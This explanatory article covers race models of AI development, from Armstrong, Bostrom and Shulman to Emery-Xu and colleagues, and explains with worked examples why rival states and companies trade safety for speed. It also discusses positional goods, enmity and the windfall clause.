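# Military AI Advantage as a Positional Good: Race Models of Why Rivals Underinvest in Safety

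## What makes military advantage a positional good, and what a race model contains

A positional good is something whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Military advantage is a standard example. A fleet of fifty warships dominates a neighbour with ten but is no match for one with two hundred. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and states compete to build systems that could bring economic and military power. Many of these scholars fear that the competitors will skimp on precautions, since precautions take time and a rival may not wait.

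Researchers study this fear with race models, mathematical games in which players choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of being first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first one about AI, and later models change its assumptions. All draw on older work about relative position in economics and about rivalry between states.

### Positional goods

Fred Hirsch, a British economist, coined the term "positional good" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never gave it a short definition. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) uses Hirsch's examples to reconstruct the definition as scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow, at least without a loss of quality. Examples include Old Master paintings, seafront land and leadership jobs. Economic growth gives more people the money to seek such goods but doesn't produce more of them, so people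 either crowd in or compete, and much of the competitive effort is wasted. For example, if ten applicants for three good jobs all study two years longer, still only three of them get the jobs.

The American economist Robert Frank shifted the emphasis from supply to comparison, calling a good positional when its value depends heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) illustrates this with two choices. Most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Housing is therefore a positional good and holiday time a nonpositional one, though the difference is a matter of degree.

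Frank then considers two rival nations that divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. A nation that consumes less than its rival may be uncomfortable, but one that is less well armed could lose its independence. Each nation therefore shifts money towards arms, and both end up with less consumption and no more security. If nations cared equally about relative consumption and relative armament, the penalty for falling behind in consumption would cancel the benefit of pulling ahead in arms, and there would be no arms race.

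This condition suggests that states will underinvest in AI safety. According to *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a blog summary of a later article, Frank regards the quality of a country's military as almost completely relative, while people seem to judge safety at work in absolute terms. A state that judges AI capability in relative terms and AI precautions in absolute terms has a reason to trade precautions for capability. Frank's evidence comes mostly from households and workers, though, so applying his argument to states and AI is reasoning by analogy.

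Military AI capability is positional only in Frank's sense, because two states can both become more capable and so its supply is not fixed. First place in military AI is also positional in Hirsch's sense, because only one state can hold it.

### Winner-take-all prizes and harm to others

Discussions of AI races often confuse positional value with winner-take-all competition, in which the first to finish gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. A patent race is winner-take-all even if the inventors want the patent only for the income. Armies are positional without being winner-take-all, since the third-strongest army in a region still deters the fourth.

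An AI race may not have a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which examines the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), notes that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. It adds that losing would be much less frightening if AI did not bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate rivals. If military AI improves gradually and the runner-up stays close behind, capability is still positional, but the leader does not gain all the benefits.

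The other feature is harm to others that the actor does not bear, which economists call an externality. Positional goods produce one kind, by lowering other people's rank. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of job candidates who start to wear expensive tailored suits. The other candidates now make a worse impression in the suits they own, so they buy better ones, and everyone's chance of getting the job returns to what it was. Factory smoke does a different kind of harm, because it damages the neighbours' lungs whatever their rank. A shared disaster, such as loss of control of an AI system, is more like the smoke because it harms every player, whoever caused it.

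*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a commercial version of this problem. A firm that deploys AI agents weighs its revenue against the cost of checking their work and its liability for failures. As the liability approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum, and the firm keeps the gains while society carries the risk. A state in an AI race differs slightly because it would be among the victims of a shared disaster, so it has reason to count its own share of the damage, though it may ignore its rival's.

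### A formula for rivalry

Catalini and colleagues also give a very simple formula for the rivalry between two states:

U_i = m_i − ψ m_j

Here U_i is the security of state i, m_i is its own AI capability, m_j is its rival's capability, and ψ is the rivalry weight. If both states' capabilities rise by Δ, each state's security changes by (1 − ψ)Δ. When ψ is 0, the rival's capability has no effect, and each state keeps the whole gain. When ψ is 1, capability is purely positional, and equal progress benefits neither state. When ψ is above 1, equal progress leaves both worse off.

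The paper then assumes that alignment, the work of keeping AI systems to what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses for alignment loses relative security if its rival carries on. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both states push alignment down towards the lowest viable level, which is below what would be best for the world. But the formula has no term for the danger of misaligned AI, so nothing in it could make the states stop reducing alignment sooner. They justify the priority on capability by saying that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. That may describe how some governments think, but a model of a government that gives any weight to the later danger would need a term for it.

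### A worked example

Suppose that states A and B each run an AI programme, which can be careful or hasty. All the numbers in this example are invented. A careful programme brings a state to 10 units of capability and a hasty one to 14. Each hasty programme adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a shared disaster that would cost each state 40 units. A hasty programme therefore costs each state 2 units in expectation, whichever state runs it. With ψ set at 1, the payoffs are:

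| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −6, B gets 2 |
| A is hasty | A gets 2, B gets −6 | A gets −4, B gets −4 |

If B is careful, A gets 0 from care and 2 from haste. If B is hasty, A gets −6 from care and −4 from haste. Haste is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both are hasty and get −4. Both end up at 14 instead of 10, so neither is ahead, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 10 percent.

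This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a reason to defect whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

Haste gives A 4 more units of capability but adds 2 units of expected damage, so A's incentive to choose it is 2 units whatever the value of the rivalry weight ψ. But ψ does affect how much each state loses when both choose haste. Compared with mutual care, mutual haste leaves each state 4 units worse off when ψ is 1, 2 units worse off when ψ is 0.5, and no worse off when ψ is 0. This is because the extra capability exactly offsets the extra expected damage when ψ is 0, while at 1 the two states' capability gains cancel and only the damage remains.

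The size of the disaster, by contrast, changes the choice. If each state would lose more than 80 units in a disaster, the added risk from a hasty programme outweighs the 4 units it brings its owner, and both states turn careful without any agreement. But a pact to be careful would benefit both at any loss above zero when ψ is 1, and above 40 when ψ is 0. When the loss is between that threshold and 80, the states underinvest in safety. So the damage each does to the other is enough on its own to cause underinvestment, and positional value widens the range of losses at which it happens.

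A winner-take-all prize widens it further. Suppose the states care only about a prize worth 50 units, which goes to the more capable state or is split evenly if they tie. A state now gains 25 units from haste instead of 4, whether its rival is careful or hasty, and the loss from a disaster would have to exceed 500 units before the states became careful on their own.

### The security dilemma

Both states in the example would gain from a binding promise. But as Oye (1985) notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises because no central authority stands above them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Frank's comparison of an arms control agreement with an enforceable contract illustrates the problem, because the agreement would make both sides better off but states find it hard to enforce.

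Under anarchy, even states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, defines the security dilemma as the tendency of policies that increase one state's security to decrease that of others. A state arms out of fear, and its rival, which can see the weapons but not the motive, arms in response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and attributes the competition to states' need to protect themselves, which can drive it even if no state wants dominance.

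Jervis uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is more likely when each side would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting the other, when mutual cooperation has a good outcome and mutual defection a bad one, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. In the worked example, a worse disaster makes exploitation less rewarding and mutual haste more harmful, both of which favour care. It also harms a careful state whose rival is hasty, which favours haste, but this effect is too small to outweigh the other two.

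The dilemma also depends on technology. It is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Two states with strong fortifications can both be secure. In the formula, a gain in the rival's defences has a low ψ. Software that finds security flaws is harder to classify as defensive or offensive, because its owner can use it to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's.

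### The debate on relative gains

A central dispute in international relations theory in the 1980s and early 1990s was whether states care about relative position. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their absolute gains and were hopeful about cooperation. Structural realists held that states worry about who gains more, and expected conflict.

The realist Joseph Grieco proposed in 1988 that a state's utility is U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to gaps. If k is 1 and a deal brings the state 3 units and its partner 7, the state values the deal at 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 and turns it down, even though it would gain in absolute terms.

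Multiplied out, Grieco's formula becomes U = (1 + k)V − kW, which ranks outcomes in the same order as V − ψW when the rivalry weight ψ equals k/(1 + k). A k of 1 corresponds to a ψ of one half, and ψ approaches 1 as k grows. Grieco's state therefore still values progress that both sides share equally, however much it worries about gaps, while a purely positional state, with ψ equal to 1, does not.

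Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the disagreement to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had generally traced it to different assumptions about what states want. Powell built a simple game that links states' concern for relative gains to these constraints, and many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases of it. The important constraint is the cost of war. Cooperation is feasible when that cost is high enough to prevent conflict, and its prospects are bleak when the cost is low, according to a summary of the debate on E-IR, an international relations website.

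If Powell is right, ψ depends partly on circumstances. A rival's gain matters to a state to the extent that the rival could later use it in an attack, so anything that makes attack less attractive should lower ψ, even if the states' attitudes toward each other don't change. A race model that fixes the players' hostility in advance cannot show this effect. The number of states also matters. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains impede cooperation much less among several states than between two.

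### When a state needs only enough

Frank's "almost" allows for exceptions, and nuclear deterrence is the main one. A state that wants only to deter attack needs enough weapons to survive a first strike and retaliate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 surviving warheads are enough, and the state has 200, hidden so well that no enemy could destroy more than half. It is then safe whether its rival has 500 warheads or 5,000. Once the state has enough warheads to deter attack, extra weapons on the other side barely reduce its security, so ψ is close to zero.

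The state's security again depends on how it compares with its rival if the rival learns to find the hidden weapons. Suppose better sensors and software let the rival destroy 90 percent of them. Only 20 warheads would survive, and the state would need 1,000 to be as secure as before. A fixed number of warheads is enough only while neither side's technology changes, which is one reason planners who are content with their arsenals might still worry about a rival's AI.

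The political scientist Samuel Huntington, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in a discussion of arms races, thought that a state that sets its arms goal in absolute terms is more likely trying to hide that it wants superiority over its rivals. Prestige can also make weapons positional, even where security does not. According to the University of Toronto's description, Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* argues that countries buy some expensive things precisely because they are expensive, much as people buy luxury goods.

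AI is a mixed case because much of it also has civilian uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that automating labour could become a source of economic competitiveness and that states could use AI in the military sphere to dominate rivals. The same system might do both. A new medicine or a cheaper harvest benefits a state regardless of what its rival has, so a state that counts these benefits will have a ψ below 1 for AI as a whole, even if its generals put ψ for military AI close to 1.

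### The parts of a race model

The worked example contains most of the parts of a race model. Its players are two states, but other models use companies or research teams, and there may be many of them. In race models, capability usually means a player's ability to build the technology, not counting any speed gained by cutting safety. Both states in the example therefore have a capability of 10, and the other 4 units come from haste. Capability and haste together make up a player's performance. The player ahead in capability is called the leader, and the player behind is called the laggard.

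A player's safety level is the extent of its precautions, usually on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The example allows only 0 or 1, but most models also allow any value in between, so a player can give up a little safety for a little speed.

The example also lacks a rule for who wins. Race models supply one with a contest success function, a formula that turns the players' performance into each one's chance of winning. A common form is:

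P(A wins) = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here a and b are the performances of players A and B, and r is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If A performs at 14 and B at 10, A has a 58 percent chance of winning when r is 1 and an 84 percent chance when r is 5. When r is very large, the better performer is almost certain to win. Decisiveness is easy to confuse with decisive advantage, which concerns how much winning is worth, not how likely it is.

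The prize in a race model is the value of winning. Many models set it at 1 and the value of a shared disaster at 0. If the race ends safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a player finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A player with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins and has no reason to cut safety. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster. Enmity and the rivalry weight ψ both express hostility, but ψ is the weight a player puts on the rival's capability relative to its own, whereas enmity measures how close a rival's victory comes to being as bad as disaster.

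Models differ on whose precautions determine the chance of disaster. The example adds up the risk from both programmes, but a model can instead tie the risk to the winner's safety level alone, on the reasoning that only a finished system can escape control. The modeller then finds the Nash equilibrium and measures underinvestment as the gap between its safety level and the level that would be best for the players together.

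A modeller also has to decide what the players know about one another, because they act on what they believe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months from an AGI breakthrough could destabilise international order, since rivals will act on rumours. In the worked example, a rumour would not change A's choice, because haste is better for A whatever B does. But if A preferred to be careful unless B was hasty, a false report that B had dropped its precautions would be enough to make A drop its own.

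## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out their model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The journal *AI and Society* published the work in 2016. How much safety the teams give up depends on their enmity, how many teams there are and what they know about one another. The mathematics can be done by hand.

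### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a shared disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk. Each team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every team.

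The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.1, no team is more than 0.1 ahead of another in capability, so a team that gives up a little over a tenth of full safety can overtake any rival that doesn't respond. If μ is 10, two teams are usually so far apart that the weaker one couldn't catch up even by dropping all precautions.

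A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε becomes slightly more likely to win. A victory at safety level s is worth s to it, while a rival's victory at the same level is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra victory is worth the difference, es. But the victories it would have had anyway are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε times its chance of winning. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, unless the teams are already at full safety. The sizes of the gain and the loss depend on what the teams know.

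### When no team knows any capability

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Research groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since the teams have the same information, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/μ, however many teams there are. The gain is therefore (ε/μ) × es and the loss is ε/n. Setting them equal gives:

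s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety and the risk is zero. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

When μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 0.50. With an enmity of 0.5, they choose full safety. Five teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 0.80. A team with four rivals has a 20 percent chance of winning, so it loses little by making its victory more dangerous, but cutting safety still helps it overtake the others as much as it would with one rival.

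### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can choose its level of safety based on x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise a team would do better by discarding some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are weaker.

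A cut in safety now goes further than before. If stronger teams are also safer, they give back part of their lead, and scores rise more slowly than capability. Write s′ for the amount by which safety rises with each unit of capability. The score then rises by only 1 − s′ per unit, so a cut of ε takes a team past rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Its chance of winning grows by:

ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′)μ^(n−1))

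Multiplying this by es gives the gain, and the loss is ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share leaves:

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

In a solution where safety is proportional to capability, s = kx and s′ = k. The equation becomes ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1). If K = en − e + 1, a team with capability x chooses safety x/K when x is below K and full safety when x is K or more.

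The risk is the average of 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities. The best of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1), so as long as μ is no greater than K:

risk = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K)

When μ is greater than K, some winners are fully safe and the risk is K^n/((n + 1)μ^n).

For two teams with μ and enmity e both at 1, K is 2. The winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety 1/3, so the risk is 0.67. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces K to 1.5 and the risk to 0.56. With five teams and an enmity of 1, K is 5 and the risk is 0.83.

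### When everyone knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it.

Suppose the leader's safety is s. To win, the runner-up must make up the gap by going just below s − Δ, and its victory would then be worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives:

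s = Δ/e

When the gap is at least as large as the enmity e, the leader can be fully safe. When the gap is smaller, the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead. For example, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. The leader's victory is worth 0.3 to the runner-up (half of 0.6), so it has no reason to cut that far.

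When enmity is below 1, there are also equilibria in which the leader is less careful, but in these the runner-up takes so few precautions that it would rather lose than win. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest equilibrium.

The gap between the two best teams averages μ/(n + 1), so when μ is no greater than e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is greater than e, some leaders reach full safety and can't use the rest of their lead to become safer. This adds (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) to the formula.

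With μ at 1, the disaster risks are:

| | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Two teams at an enmity of 0.5 face no risk when neither knows its own or its rival's capability. Once each learns its own capability, the risk is 56 percent. Part of the reason is that a weak team now knows it will rarely win if it is careful, so it has little to lose by being careless.

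But even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1, now chooses a safety level of only 2/3. This is because strong teams use much of their advantage to be safer, which narrows the range of scores to 1/3, compared with 1 in the ignorant race. A small cut in safety therefore overtakes three times as many possible rivals.

Public knowledge creates a different danger, because a strong leader can discover a strong rival just behind it. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ raised to 4, so that capability matters a great deal, the risk is zero if they know nothing, 8 percent if each knows its own capability and 23 percent if capabilities are public. Private knowledge is dangerous only if both teams have a capability below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. Public knowledge is dangerous whenever the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other, which happens 44 percent of the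 time. As μ grows, the private risk falls as 1/μ^n and the public risk only as 1/μ.

At low enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the middle row of the table shows. A leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead has no reason to take any risk, but a team that knows only its own capability can never be sure its lead is that large.

Armstrong and colleagues call the harmful effect of knowledge an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from true information. They suggest that teams might share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

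The result depends on the model's other assumptions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a later model in which making capabilities public usually lowers the risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### Why more teams can lower the risk

Adding teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged when capabilities are unknown or public, but can lower it when they are private. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the risk falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

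The total risk is lower with five teams than with two, even though each team is less careful at a given capability. With two teams, any team with a capability of 1.5 or more is fully safe. With five, a team needs a capability of 3. But there is danger only if the winner falls below the threshold, which means that every team must. Two teams both fall below 1.5 with probability (1.5/6)², or 6.3 percent. Five teams all fall below 3 with probability (3/6)^5, or 3.1 percent. When every team does fall short, the best of five is usually closer to the threshold than the better of two, so the average risk is 1/6 instead of 1/3. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding average risk gives the two totals.

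Adding teams lowers the risk only when capability matters a great deal. At the same enmity but with μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the private-knowledge risk from 56 to 72 percent. The two-team and five-team curves cross when μ is about 3.8. The effect also depends on teams not knowing one another's capabilities. If capabilities are public and μ is 6, the risk rises from 8 percent with two teams to 19 percent with five, because more teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

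Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

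### A race without luck

In this model the highest score always wins. If capabilities are public, a runner-up that is too far behind knows it cannot win, so it has no reason to cut corners. In a real race the leading project might run into a technical dead end, and a team in third place might stumble on the right approach. Luck gives weaker teams a chance of winning, and so a reason to cut corners, but it also reduces the benefit of a small cut in safety, which no longer turns certain defeat into certain victory. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and researchers build models with uncertain winners partly to find out.

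The teams also choose their level of safety only once, so they can't become more careful as the danger gets clearer or react when a rival drops its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be refined with a dynamic process, fuzzier information, and different levels of enmity between different teams. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they offer the model as a guide to safer development only if its results persist in more realistic models.

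The model also assumes that a careless loser does no harm, although a loser's half-finished system might escape control too. In the main version of their model, Jensen and colleagues give every player its own chance of causing a disaster, whoever wins. They also drop the assumption that the best performer always wins, and instead make each player's chance of winning equal to its share of the total performance.

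In their model, players buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A small subsidy to one player can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one brings the risk arbitrarily close to zero, because the favoured player can win easily and use the rest of its computing power for safety. The original model has a similar result, in which the leader is fully safe, so that result doesn't depend on the highest score always winning.

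### How bad a rival's victory is

Enmity combines two things that are easy to think of separately, the wish to beat a rival and the fear of disaster. Let W be what a team's own safe victory is worth to it, L the value of a rival's safe victory, and D the value of a disaster, all on any scale one likes. Putting them on the model's scale of 0 to 1 gives:

e = (W − L)/(W − D)

If W is 100, L is 20 and D is −60, enmity is 80/160, or 0.5. If the disaster is worse, so that D is −300, enmity drops to 0.2, though the team likes its rival no better. In the model, then, a team that takes the danger more seriously has lower enmity.

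An enmity of 1 is therefore a strong assumption. If the disaster is human extinction, a team with an enmity of 1 is as willing to see everyone die as to see its rival succeed. But Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model also fits a lesser disaster, such as one that leads to a complete ban on the technology, as long as it hits every competitor equally. A team could well consider a rival's monopoly as bad as such a disaster.

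*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats an observation by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control for the same reason.

But a government with an enmity below 1, which prefers defeat to disaster, may still accept a double-digit risk of disaster. If its enmity is 0.8, it values its rival's safe victory at 0.2, on a scale where its own victory is worth 1 and disaster 0. A gamble with equal chances of victory and disaster is worth 0.5, so it would choose the gamble over letting its rival win safely.

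Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success. Their formula for teams ignorant of capabilities still works in that range. With two teams and μ at 1, doubling enmity from 1 to 2 raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. When capabilities are public, the same increase makes no difference, because the runner-up has already given up all its precautions at an enmity of 1.

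### Is an unsafe AI a poor weapon?

In the model, safety can only reduce performance. This assumption is doubtful for military systems, because a commander has little use for a weapon that might ignore orders or fail under fire. If safer systems also perform better, the pressure to win should make AI safer.

US policy partly reflects this view. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed in June 2026, directs security agencies to adopt AI faster but also requires that it be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. In the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen reads the memorandum as treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz sees a gap between its wording and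 what people believe about how the administration will carry it out.

Jensen and colleagues include a number in their model for how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It can be zero or negative when only safe systems perform well. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but dangerous. In that case, even closely matched rivals stay safe, but Jensen and colleagues think a real trade-off between safety and performance is more likely.

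The history of military procurement also suggests that armed forces can want reliable weapons and still rush them. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to field robust systems, and often accept extra weight or size to get them. But they also accept accidents as part of preparing for war, and under pressure they skip tests. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused one of the crashes, which killed 19 of the 30. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, even though the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

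The Osprey's failures hurt mainly its owner, which therefore had good reason to avoid them, whereas much of the harm from a shared disaster would fall on others. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, grant that the design that gives the greatest competitive advantage may also reduce some shared risks, but they argue that serious trade-offs remain common and give examples from nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act even if they lost contact with him. He knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Keeping forces on high alert, or leaving warheads without permissive action links (locks that prevent anyone from using a warhead without a code), likewise made the weapons more useful in a war but increased the risk.

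A simple change to the model shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that precautions up to some level f don't slow a team down, because a useful weapon needs them anyway, and that only further precautions do. No team will then choose a safety level below f. Without this floor, two ignorant teams with μ and e at 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5, so a floor of 0.3 makes no difference, while a floor of 0.8 cuts the risk from 50 to 20 percent. The objection therefore matters only if a working weapon needs more safety than racing teams would choose anyway. Ordinary reliability may not be enough, since a system could pass every field exercise and still behave differently in a rare, untested situation.

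Recent evidence suggests that developers and governments do face a trade-off between safety and speed. A January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, says that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's precautions use a measurable amount of compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* predicts that the added safeguards will also lengthen the time between releases.

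Companies have nonetheless given up some speed for safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work and that both it and Anthropic were slowing the release of some models, though neither was stopping. This roughly matches the model's prediction for moderate values of μ and e, where teams give up part of their safety and keep the rest. It would also be expected if some safety measures helped a company at least as much as they slowed it, so the episode doesn't show how large the trade-off is.

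### Sharing the prize

Since enmity drives the race, anything that makes defeat less painful should make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study a more specific proposal, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020. Under this clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes.

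Their version adds two numbers to the model. One is τ, the share of the prize that the winner must give away. The other is donation enmity, d, which measures how bad it is for a company when money goes to the good causes instead of to itself. At 0 a donation is as good as its own profit, and at 1 it is as bad as disaster. A safe victory is now worth 1 − τd to the winner. A loser gets the same, less (1 − τ)e, because it minds only the part that its rival keeps. Dividing both payoffs by 1 − τd puts the winner back at 1, and the race is then the original one with a lower enmity:

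new enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5, μ is 1 and capabilities will be public. If they pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk of disaster drops from 42 to 25 percent. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.58, even though the winner gives half its profits away, because a profit is more likely.

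If they pledge everything, enmity disappears and both are fully safe. Each then gets 1 − d for certain, so the pledge is worth making if 1 − d is more than a company expects from racing without it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, two companies would sign if donation enmity were no more than about 0.4. Five companies would sign if it were as high as 0.67. At that level, they would rather see a rival win than donate the money, but they would sign anyway because the race among five is so dangerous. Bova and colleagues find in general that companies have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

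Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to leave a clause they had signed, even after learning who is ahead. For example, suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause. At a donation enmity of 0.2, pledging 56 percent of the prize is enough to make the leader fully safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

That is too optimistic about leaders that are far ahead. A leader that would be fully safe anyway gains nothing from the clause and loses whatever it would rather not donate. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, the leader is in this position 56 percent of the time. But its departure would do little harm to safety, because under a full pledge with a donation enmity of 0.2, a leader does better by leaving only if its safety level without the clause would be above 0.8.

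Two of the proposal's conditions are harder to meet. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block it. The companies must also believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

A further problem between states is that the model needs a prize the winner can divide, such as profits or market share. A state could promise to share the medicines and income its AI produces, which would lower its rival's enmity to the extent that the rival was racing for them. But it can't share a military lead in the same way, because a lead is a positional good.

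## The Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model: how decisive a small lead is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI or a new biological weapon. Luck partly decides who wins, whereas in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny.

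The other rules are the same as in the Armstrong model with two teams. A state's performance, like a team's score, is its capability minus its safety level.

### From a certain winner to a likely one

State A's chance of winning is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(a − b)))

Here a and b are the performances of states A and B, exp is the exponential function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. This logistic formula depends on the difference between the two performances, whereas the earlier formula with r depends on their ratio. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it because the size of the gap seems to matter in real races. The formula also works when a state's performance is negative, which happens when its safety level exceeds its capability.

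When m is 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins 52.5 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10, and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the two-team version of the Armstrong model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works, since a weaker state might find it first. They expect m to be high when the new technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows how money and staff turn into progress. By that reasoning, m is higher in a race to scale up a known method than in a race to invent a new kind of AI.

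### Why decisive races are dangerous

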